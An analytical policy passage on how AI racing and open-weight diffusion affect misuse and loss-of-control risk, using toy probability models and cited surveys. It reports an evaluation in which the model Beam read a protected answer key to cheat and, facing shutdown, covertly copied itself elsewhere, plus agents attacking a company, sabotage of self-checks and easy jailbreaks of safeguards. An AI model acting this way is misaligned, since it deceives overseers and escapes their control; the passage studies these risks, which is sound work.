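In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to people who want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. She thinks it is more realistic, and less authoritarian, to accept that these capabilities will spread and to build defenses during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling which systems exist and who has them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

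A faster race can widen the capability gap between leading and open-weight models without giving defenders more time to prepare. Suppose the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles every six months, and open-weight models are nine months behind. The leading models are then one and a half doublings ahead, so they can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If racing cuts the doubling time to three months and the lag stays at nine, the leading models are three doublings ahead and can complete tasks eight times as long. Defenders still have only nine months between seeing a dangerous capability in a leading model and facing it in one that anyone can download.

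Whether this makes misuse worse depends on how long it takes to build the defense. If a defense is ready T months after a capability first appears, and attackers get the capability after L months, the attackers' advantage over the defense is

G = r × (T − L)

Here r is the pace of progress at the frontier, and a negative G means the defenders are ahead. The table uses a nine-month lag and the two rates of progress from the example.

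| Time to build the defense | Doubling every six months | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, such as a software fix | Defenders ahead by half a doubling | Defenders ahead by one doubling |
| 24 months, such as a new vaccine | Attackers ahead by two and a half doublings | Attackers ahead by five doublings |

Racing therefore widens whichever gap already exists. It helps where defenders can finish within the lag and hurts where they can't.

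This assumes that AI does not speed up the defense. If it does, racing is less harmful, but the speedup has to be large just to keep the attackers' advantage from growing. If the pace doubles in the vaccine example, defenders would have to finish in 16.5 months instead of 24. AI may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to everyone.

Even in software, where a fix can be quick to write, putting the full defense in place may take longer than the lag. An article in Lawfare explains that developers have to test a fix for conflicts with other programs, and the administrators who install it have to test it again while keeping their systems running. Testing matters because a faulty update can itself cause disruption, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024.

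Publishing a fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment with Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. In the formula, T has to run until users have installed the fix, and a hospital with old equipment may never install it.

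A race also makes capabilities develop and spread to attackers sooner. A capability that would have reached attackers in two years may reach them in one, when governments have trained fewer specialists and hospitals have replaced fewer old computers. Defenders are less prepared even if the lag between development and spread stays the same, because much of this preparation happens regardless of when a particular AI model appears.

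### Misuse by whoever wins the race

A government or company that wins the race to very powerful AI could misuse it before anyone else has it. Safeguards would help little, because the winner could turn them off. OpenAI and AISI both turned safeguards off, for legitimate reasons, in the hacking tests of July 2026.

Few people could do this, but the risk is not necessarily small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five organizations have such systems. Each year, there is a 1% chance in each organization that someone in charge tries to use its system to seize power, and a 10% chance that such an attempt succeeds. That gives an expected 0.005 successes a year, half the number expected from the 100 million users in the earlier example of wider access. Nearly all of those users were harmless, and the rest had a weaker tool. A successful seizure of power could also do much more damage than a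 single attack by one of those users.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. Someone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers, police officers and officials, many of whom may refuse. A person with sole command of these copies would depend on far fewer people.

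Success at alignment could make this danger worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider AGI that could overpower humanity if it tried. Such an AGI may seize power for its own ends if it is misaligned, but if it is aligned, the people who control it can use its power against everyone else. This misuse requires at least some alignment, because a dictator cannot carry out a plan with a system that pursues other goals.

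Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AGI is misaligned and a 10% chance that its controller is malicious. If a malicious controller succeeds whenever the AGI is aligned, the chance of catastrophic misuse is 8%. Alignment research that cuts the chance of misalignment to 5% raises the chance of misuse to 9.5%. If every misaligned AGI also causes a catastrophe, the combined risk still falls from 28% to 14.5%. The higher misuse risk is a reason to worry more about who controls the AGI, but it doesn't justify leaving the AGI misaligned.

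Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the trade-off as an empirical question to investigate for each alignment technique, and argue that some techniques could in principle avoid increasing misuse. For example, a developer might build a system that pursues users' goals but refuses to help anyone, including the developer, seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less optimistic about present methods, many of which they think plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it follow harmful instructions more reliably, unless something else prevents it.

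Safeguards against misuse need not be in the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making models harder to manipulate, using AI control methods, and above all good governance. For example, a company might require several people to approve any change to its most powerful system and give outsiders a record of how it uses the system. These measures slow the company down, so they are easy to drop in a race. Secrecy makes them even harder to maintain, because outsiders cannot object to a project they do not know about.

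An insider could also act without the organization's approval. An engineer with access to a model's training might secretly train it to obey them, or use an internal version that has no filters. This would be easier with fewer people checking the work. Nobody has shown that this has happened at a leading developer, so the probability is very uncertain.

Amodei's main concern in the statement on open-weight models is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people more deeply than was possible before. He calls it "irrelevant" whether such a government's models have open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. His secondary concerns include other people using AI for cyberattacks and biological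 attacks, and he thinks open weights can increase those risks.

If Amodei is right about authoritarian governments, a country could stop all open releases and still face his worst case. His argument also gives a democratic country a reason to race, because it might be less likely than its rival to misuse AI. That reason is stronger if the race will produce a dominant winner anyway, and weaker if racing makes a dominant winner more likely.

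Suppose a democracy and an authoritarian state are equally likely to win, and the democracy would misuse its power with probability 5% and the authoritarian state with probability 50%. The chance that the winner misuses its power is then 27.5%. If the democracy races and raises its chance of winning to 70%, that figure falls to 18.5%. But if the race also doubles the chance that anyone gains this much power, from 20% to 40%, the overall risk of misuse rises from 5.5% to 7.4%, even though the safer country is more likely to win.

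Amodei's proposals mostly avoid this problem. He wants the United States to withhold advanced chips from China and crack down on distillation, which slows the rival instead of speeding up the leader. His company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from both measures. That does not make the argument wrong, but policymakers should also consult people with less to gain about the Chinese government's intentions.

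### Hurried safeguards and poor security

A developer that expects a rival to release first may cut short its alignment work and its precautions against misuse. These precautions include testing which dangerous tasks the model can do, training it to refuse them, building filters, and paying people to look for ways around the refusals and filters.

Z.ai recognized the danger of GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. It contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

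The safeguards were weak even after the two weeks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got around them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques did not work on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic, a competitor, has an interest in this comparison, but AISI also found the safeguards on recent open-weight models weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again a few times.

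Competition may not have been to blame, since Z.ai might have thought two weeks was enough even without rivals. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a longer delay would mainly have given defenders more time. If Z.ai had waited three months, the buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 would have been more than 50% longer, provided that no other company released a similar model first. Competition matters most to that condition, because each developer can say that waiting achieves nothing if the others don't wait.

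Governments could make everyone wait, but they have not. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models covers certain closed models and reportedly excludes open-weight ones.

Theft can remove the buffer altogether. A spy who copies a leading model's weights gets its capabilities at once, without the filters the company runs around it. Good security takes time and slows research, because staff have to work on isolated networks, ask for permission and share less with colleagues, so a developer in a race has a reason to put it off. Racing also makes theft more rewarding, because a faster pace puts the leaders further ahead in capability.

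A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, so most criminals would not get it. The theft therefore adds mainly to the danger from states. A country that races to stay ahead of an authoritarian rival may end up supplying that rival with its best model. Pilz and colleagues list industrial espionage among the ways capabilities spread. US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance.

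### Building the defenses first

In simeon_c's argument for racing, a responsible developer builds defenses before dangerous AI spreads widely. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page account of a model it did not intend to release, and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The partners had a head start of a little under five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public.

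The head start seems to have helped. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, so attackers got a model nearly as strong on that test. Yet by October 6, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert cites as an argument against banning open models. The repairs may have worked, but attackers may also have needed longer to adopt the model, and an attack run on private computers leaves no record at an AI company for investigators to find.

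As with the argument for a safe lead, this strategy works only if the lead lasts long enough and the leader uses it for defense instead of its next model. The Next Web quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. But defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents attacked the company.

Pilz and colleagues warn that a better model may not be enough to defend against a worse one in fields that strongly favor the attacker. Biology may be one of these fields. Amodei fears that a capable model could quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defense would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a worry that still needs testing. If he is right, a leader with a nine-month head start could be very careful and still not have a defense ready in time.

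The strategy also assumes that the leader does not bring the danger forward. Anthropic could reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability in the same month, so holding back Mythos Preview's development would have gained little. This is a fair defense of one company's decision but a poor defense of the race as a whole, because OpenAI could say the same about Anthropic. If both had taken another year, defenders might have had up to a year longer to prepare, depending on how soon Z.ai or another follower would have reached the same ability without the two leaders getting there first.

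Racing could therefore reduce the misuse of AI for hacking if a careful developer leads and organizations install fixes quickly, but could increase it otherwise. Racing is more likely to increase than reduce misuse for biological weapons and misuse by governments. A government that sets m_R to zero assumes that these effects cancel out, but the evidence on lags, safeguards and control of the leading systems gives no reason to expect that.

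## Ways that diffusion changes loss-of-control risk

Diffusion may increase loss-of-control risk because a system needs less capability to escape correction when it is watched less closely. An agent that a large developer's security staff would stop within days might run for months at a small company with no such staff. The mapping may therefore understate the effect of diffusion, since it is based on the assumption that ordinary users do not have AI systems capable enough to escape correction.

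Diffusion can also let more organizations build advanced systems and lead people to hand over decisions that they cannot later take back. But with more users, more people might notice that something is wrong. The change in risk from diffusion, c_D, could therefore be positive or negative.

### More developers

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that spreading a model can be dangerous even if the model is useless for making weapons. If it can help with AI research, they argue, its spread will let more organizations work at the frontier and make a pause harder to coordinate. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI.

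In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Asya Bergal describes a more extreme case, in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She observes that large organizations make most of the progress in AI, but smaller teams soon reproduce their results with far fewer resources. She also doubts that these organizations could keep their software secret from a determined thief.

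If each of n developers has a probability p of losing control, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1% each, that is about 3% for three developers and 26% for 30.

Developers' failures are probably not independent, because developers use similar training methods, read the same safety research and sometimes train on each other's outputs. They may therefore miss the same flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI at a certain level is hard to control. If it is, each developer has a 10% chance of failing, and otherwise none fail. Each developer's overall risk is still 1%, but the combined risk grows much more slowly with the number of developers than it would if failures were independent.

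| How failures are related | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.0% | 26% |
| Developers share a 10% chance that control is hard | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Either all fail or none do | 1% | 1% |

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If a fourth developer with a 10% risk joins three that each have a 1% risk, the combined risk rises from 3% to 12.7%, again assuming independence. If the three careful developers then halve their own risk, the total falls only to 11.3%. A country with many developers may therefore gain more from a minimum standard that binds the least careful developers than from further improvements by the most careful.

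Diffusion makes a pause harder to agree on because more developers have to accept it. If each developer would independently accept a pause with 90% probability, the chance that all accept is 73% with three developers and 4% with 30. However, a government can order every developer in its territory to stop, so the number of countries with frontier developers may matter more than the number of companies.

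Becoming a frontier developer is expensive for now. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new open-weight model for which one stage of training took 10,500 advanced chips four weeks. The result was roughly competitive with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June. A company that downloads Beam can modify it much more cheaply, but this does not make the company a frontier developer. The number of frontier developers would grow quickly if downloadable models became good enough to do most of the research, or if individuals could afford far more computing power.

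Barnett and Scher's ratings somewhat support the mapping. They rate loss-of-control risk as high and misuse risk as low if a US government project races for superintelligence but limits the spread of AI. They rate both risks as high if today's light regulation continues, with companies racing and capable models spreading. Going by these ratings, spreading the models mainly adds misuse risk. But "high" is the top of their scale, so a further increase in loss-of-control risk would not show up.

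### Less supervision and no recall

When more organizations run agents, there are more chances for one to escape control. If 10,000 companies run agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of an agent doing something seriously unauthorized, there would be 100 incidents a year on average. If the companies stop 99% of them in time, one escapes control, and if they stop only 80%, 20 do.

Few of these would threaten anyone outside the company. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to obtain computing power, spread, and survive attempts to remove it, and the models most companies run are probably not capable enough to do this. But if the capability lag stays at several months, companies with no security staff could soon be running agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

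OpenAI ended that episode by stopping all use of the research model involved, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to release openly, but another can still publish one just as capable. It adds that when harmless further training weakens a model's safeguards, standard tests often fail to detect it. Some copies may therefore become less safe even if the original was well aligned.

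Suppose researchers discover, six months after an open-weight model's release, that it sabotages checks on its own work. The developer can only issue a warning. If 10,000 businesses use the model, and half of the remaining users replace it every three months, 625 will still be running it a year later.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated why American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that these models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track, which gives some idea of how hard removal would be.

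*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report as a warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees' Republican chairmen base that warning on the experience with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen write that replacing AI models derived from Chinese ones "can take months of work", but that finding them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Replacement could plausibly take months for a company that knows which models it uses, but years across an economy where companies don't know.

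The chairmen are worried about Beijing's influence, not about AI escaping human control. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that dependence on Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over other countries, and even a perfectly obedient model can create that dependence. But if a widely used model from any country turned out to be misaligned, whoever had to remove it would have the same trouble finding the copies. One of the committees' 12 recommendations, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, would help with both problems.

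### How an open-weight developer assesses the risk

Reflection AI rated Beam's loss-of-control risk as "Limited" in November 2026. It considered whether people can audit what the model has done, whether tests before release reveal how it will behave later, and whether people can intervene.

To test whether Beam would weaken controls over itself, the company had another AI model run 16 simulated scenarios, 20 times each, and grade the transcripts. Each scenario gave Beam an ordinary task and a chance to evade a control that the task did not require it to touch.

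Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight of its work. In the scenarios about evaluations, it cheated at a rate of 10%, by reading a protected answer key after working out its own answers. In the three scenarios about staying in operation without permission, the rate was 30%.

All the violations behind that 0.3 came from one of the three scenarios, in which Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job. Beam began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish, and never disclosed this, though it had typically acknowledged beforehand that it was not allowed to do so. If the invalid runs that Reflection AI discarded were spread evenly across the scenarios, Beam did this in roughly nine out of ten runs of that scenario.

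Reflection AI calls the rates low and notes that Beam's stated aim was to complete the task, not to preserve itself. That is only partly reassuring, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to complete a task. Several of the models that Reflection AI compared with Beam did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered the copy and scored zero in the copying scenario. A more capable version of such a model might notice, and its score could get worse even if its alignment had not changed.

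The evidence on auditing is better. A monitor that read the models' output could detect most of the behaviors tested at least as well in Beam as in GLM-5.3-Flash, a similar Chinese model, but this helps only operators who use a monitor.

The "Limited" rating is relative to similar open-weight models. Many successive releases could each add little risk by this measure and still add up to a large increase. Reflection AI also considered the oversight Beam will have in real-world use, but anyone who downloads the weights can decide how much oversight to have.

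Reflection AI is also testing Beam outside simulations by having it run a vending business in the cafeteria of the company's New York office. Beam sets prices and finds suppliers, while outside controls cap its spending and a person approves bank transfers. The trial should give better evidence of how the model behaves when the consequences are real, but it was still under way when the company published its rating.

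Scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, and they divided the problem much as the mapping does. Their requests on open-weight models mostly address misuse. For example, they ask for tests of what a model can do after someone retrains it for harm. Their requests on loss of control are mostly about leading developers, and include tests that still work when a model recognizes them and ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI. But they also warn that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. They want infrastructure for identifying agents, so people can trace an agent's actions, and shared reporting of serious incidents. Both would be most useful where many organizations run agents and no single company can see them all.

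### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in capability. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labor has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to listen to them if its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits.

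The same applies to companies. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI does most of the work, less income reaches households, and companies have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people remain well off but lose influence over the economy's direction. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

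Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on checking its AI's decisions is slower than one that does not, and so loses business. Companies that profit from AI can also spend their profits influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. They also conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

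How quickly competition would do this depends on how much companies gain by giving up control. Suppose companies that let AI make their decisions start with a tenth of the market, and their sales grow 10% a year relative to everyone else's. They would need 23 years to reach half the market, or about eight if the advantage were 30% a year. Other companies could copy them, which would speed up the shift. A law requiring human review could remove the advantage within one country, but not for competitors abroad.

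Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats society as passive. He points out that its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce opposition that slows or reverses a trend. He expects major conflict over AI as it spreads, and thinks the expectation of extremely advanced AI could cause an abrupt social change, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

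Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that AI would weaken it. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. Later, people might have lost the leverage that made earlier resistance effective. The danger therefore depends largely on whether people resist before society comes to rely on AI, and a slower process makes that more likely.

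Some of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is not loss of control in the sense used here. A company's AI might do exactly what the owners want while the workers lose their income, which is a transfer of power from some people to others. The situation becomes passive loss of control when the owners, too, can no longer tell whether the system works as they intended, or can no longer do without it.

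Even so, gradual loss of control is the clearest way that diffusion itself could cause a loss of control. No laboratory, however reckless, could cause it without customers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as unintentional and involving many AI systems. The paper concludes that society would have to do much of the work of managing the risk, including making sure that people can still meet their needs.

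An institution can adopt AI without becoming dependent on it. For example, a tax office that uses AI to decide appeals could keep enough trained staff to decide one in ten by hand. Those staff could compare their decisions with the AI's and take over more of the work if the AI went wrong. But the office would save less money this way, and a government eager to show results from AI might cut those jobs first.

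### Money and data from users

Wide use of AI can also speed up frontier development. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, links the worldwide adoption of Chinese AI to faster improvement at Chinese laboratories. Open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, and USCC expects the data from this use to help developers improve their models.

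Diffusion has so far affected loss-of-control risk less through sales. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers charge low prices, lose a lot of money and rely on state support. Some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so foreign customers may bring in more money later.

How much foreign sales speed up a developer depends on how much they add to its training budget. Suppose again that the cost of a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. A developer that uses foreign sales to add 3% to its training budget reaches each new capability about ten days sooner. If the sales double its budget, it gains more than seven months. In that case, a government that prioritizes adoption could end up with a frontier developer even if it didn't intend to. The resulting risk can be counted under either diffusion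 or racing, but including it under both would count it twice.

### More people to notice and respond

Open models let outsiders study AI without a company's permission. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Researchers can look inside such a model, alter it and repeat each other's experiments. What they learn may help developers align later models, including closed ones.

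But developers could give selected researchers the same access without publishing the weights. Even with published weights, researchers cannot easily find out which part of the training caused a behavior if they lack the training data. Özcan and colleagues point out that developers of "open" models often withhold it. The newest problems may also appear first in models that outsiders never see, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

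Wide use can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in tests. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has a 1% chance of seeing the failure. With 100 million uses a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day. Even if users notice and report only one case in 1,000, the developer hears about it roughly every ten days. Something like this happened with emotional dependence on ChatGPT, which users were discussing on Reddit nearly six months before journalists reported it.

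Learning from small failures works best for mistakes that a model makes regardless of the circumstances. A misaligned system that behaved well until it had a good chance of success would produce few such failures, however many people used it. The most serious warnings of 2026 also came from tests at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, before wide use could reveal anything.

Warnings are also more useful when a company hosts its model, because it can act on them much more easily than if it had published the weights. Wide use of hosted models that are well behind the frontier could therefore lower the risk of active loss of control, as long as companies respond to what they learn. Publishing the weights of highly capable agents is more likely to raise that risk.

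The other argument for diffusion is that no single AI system would hold decisive power if many organizations had capable ones. A system that escaped control would face others that could help people detect and contain it. But Barnett and Scher call the net effect of having many developers on the distribution of power "unclear", because someone who wants to seize power could still use methods such as extortion. They also doubt that defensive technology can keep up in every field, especially biology. A misaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses.

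The protection from having many systems depends on whether they fail together. In the example of 30 developers with a 1% risk each, independent failures give a 26% chance that at least one loses control but only a 4% chance that two or more do, so there would usually be 29 working systems to help contain an escaped one. If all 30 share the same flaw, the chance of any failure is only 1%, but no working system is left to help. More developers are therefore worse if one escaped system is enough for a catastrophe, but may be better if the others can contain it. A country whose companies all run altered copies of the same model would get little of this protection.

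## Weighing misuse against loss of control

Diffusion and racing can each change both risks, so a government comparing strategies has to decide how much each risk matters. A less likely catastrophe can deserve more attention if it would do more harm, if nobody could recover from it, or if a little effort would prevent it.

### Probability

The most detailed forecasts of AI misuse concern epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely people are to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

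Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. If the experts were right about what such a test score implies, the higher figure should already apply. They may have been wrong, because a model can answer questions about failed experiments well without being much help to a novice in the lab.

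The randomized trial with novices supports that doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict its result. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the three core tasks, about five times the actual rate. After learning the result, the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people still counted if they did $1 trillion in damage, so the 0.2% can't simply replace the earlier figures in this report. The respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%.

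Forecasts of a larger AI catastrophe usually combine misuse with loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid AI progress by 2030 as with slow progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. That already fits poorly with the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or beat the best humans at both physical and mental tasks.

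*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) separates the two risks. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 AI experts how likely catastrophes were over the next five years. On average, the experts put the chance at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment if organizations took no new precautions. But an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy, so a computer worm that passed the cost threshold would count the same as a pandemic. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the two averages come from partly different groups, and people who study a danger for a living may overrate it.

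*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question specified no deadline or cause, so someone who feared an engineered plague more than a rogue AI could have given the same answer as someone with the opposite fear. Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a slightly reworded version.

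Other arguments also rely on survey results like these. Roussel and colleagues defend the 15% risk of catastrophe in their model of two racing states partly by citing Grace and colleagues, who found that 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That finding is a share of researchers and is compatible with many different probabilities of catastrophe, so the 15% is a judgment, though a defensible one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. The models learned from what people have written on the subject, so their answers are not an independent check.

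In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he was publicly backing Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from the company with a warning, and that he said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome that could include a dictatorship or a plague. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method exists for determining such odds. Hubinger knows more than almost anyone about how alignment research is going, but he has no past cases to check his estimate against.

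The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) still circulate. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. He defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of freedom. Ord wrote before ChatGPT existed, and his pandemic figure covers attacks and accidents, with or without AI.

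| Who answered | Harm | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and biology experts (Williams and colleagues) | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| AI experts (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | 2025 to 2030 | 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, about 17% from misalignment |
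| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years from 2020 | 10% |

These numbers can't be ranked directly because they cover different periods and death tolls, and some are means while others are medians. The 0.3% risk of an epidemic is for a single year, while the 10% risk of an AI catastrophe is for the whole period to 2100. A constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 20% over 75 years. The epidemic is therefore more likely, as one would expect, because it has to kill only 100,000 people to count, while the AI catastrophe has to kill more than 800 million. The figures from Saeri and colleagues are means, while the other surveys' figures in the table are medians. In the 2023 survey, the mean was three times the median.

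Estimates of different events can still be compared when one event includes the other. Extinction within a decade would almost certainly count as a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2050, so Hubinger must give that broader event more than 10% too. The median expert gave it 5%, even with rapid progress. The difference in wording cannot explain that gap, so he and the panel do disagree.

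### Severity

Suppose AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An attack that killed so many would be among the worst crimes in history, but more than 99.9% of people would survive it.

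Extinction would kill more than 5,000 times as many. Even a 0.01% annual chance of it means 800,000 expected deaths a year.

Forecasters expect most catastrophes to fall short of extinction. In a 2022 tournament that covered all causes, including nuclear war, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the experts expected about a third of catastrophes to end in extinction and the superforecasters about a ninth.

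Permanent loss of control is harder to place on this scale because it need not kill anyone. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says that "most people could die" if that happens. People could also live comfortably under systems they cannot correct. Some would consider that a modest loss, while others would consider it almost as bad as extinction because humanity could never again change course. This disagreement may matter less than the variation in the probabilities. If half of all such losses killed everyone and the other half left people comfortable but powerless, the average harm would be between 50% and 100% of extinction, depending on how bad powerlessness is. That range spans a factor of two, while the probabilities vary by a factor of ten or more.

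### Counting future generations

Extinction also prevents future generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants could survive for a very long time.

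About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, 130 trillion people would be born over the next million years, roughly 16,000 times as many as are alive now. Nearly all of them would still be born after an epidemic that killed a million people. Anyone who counts future people equally will therefore give far more weight to the risk that is more likely to cause permanent harm, which is usually loss of control.

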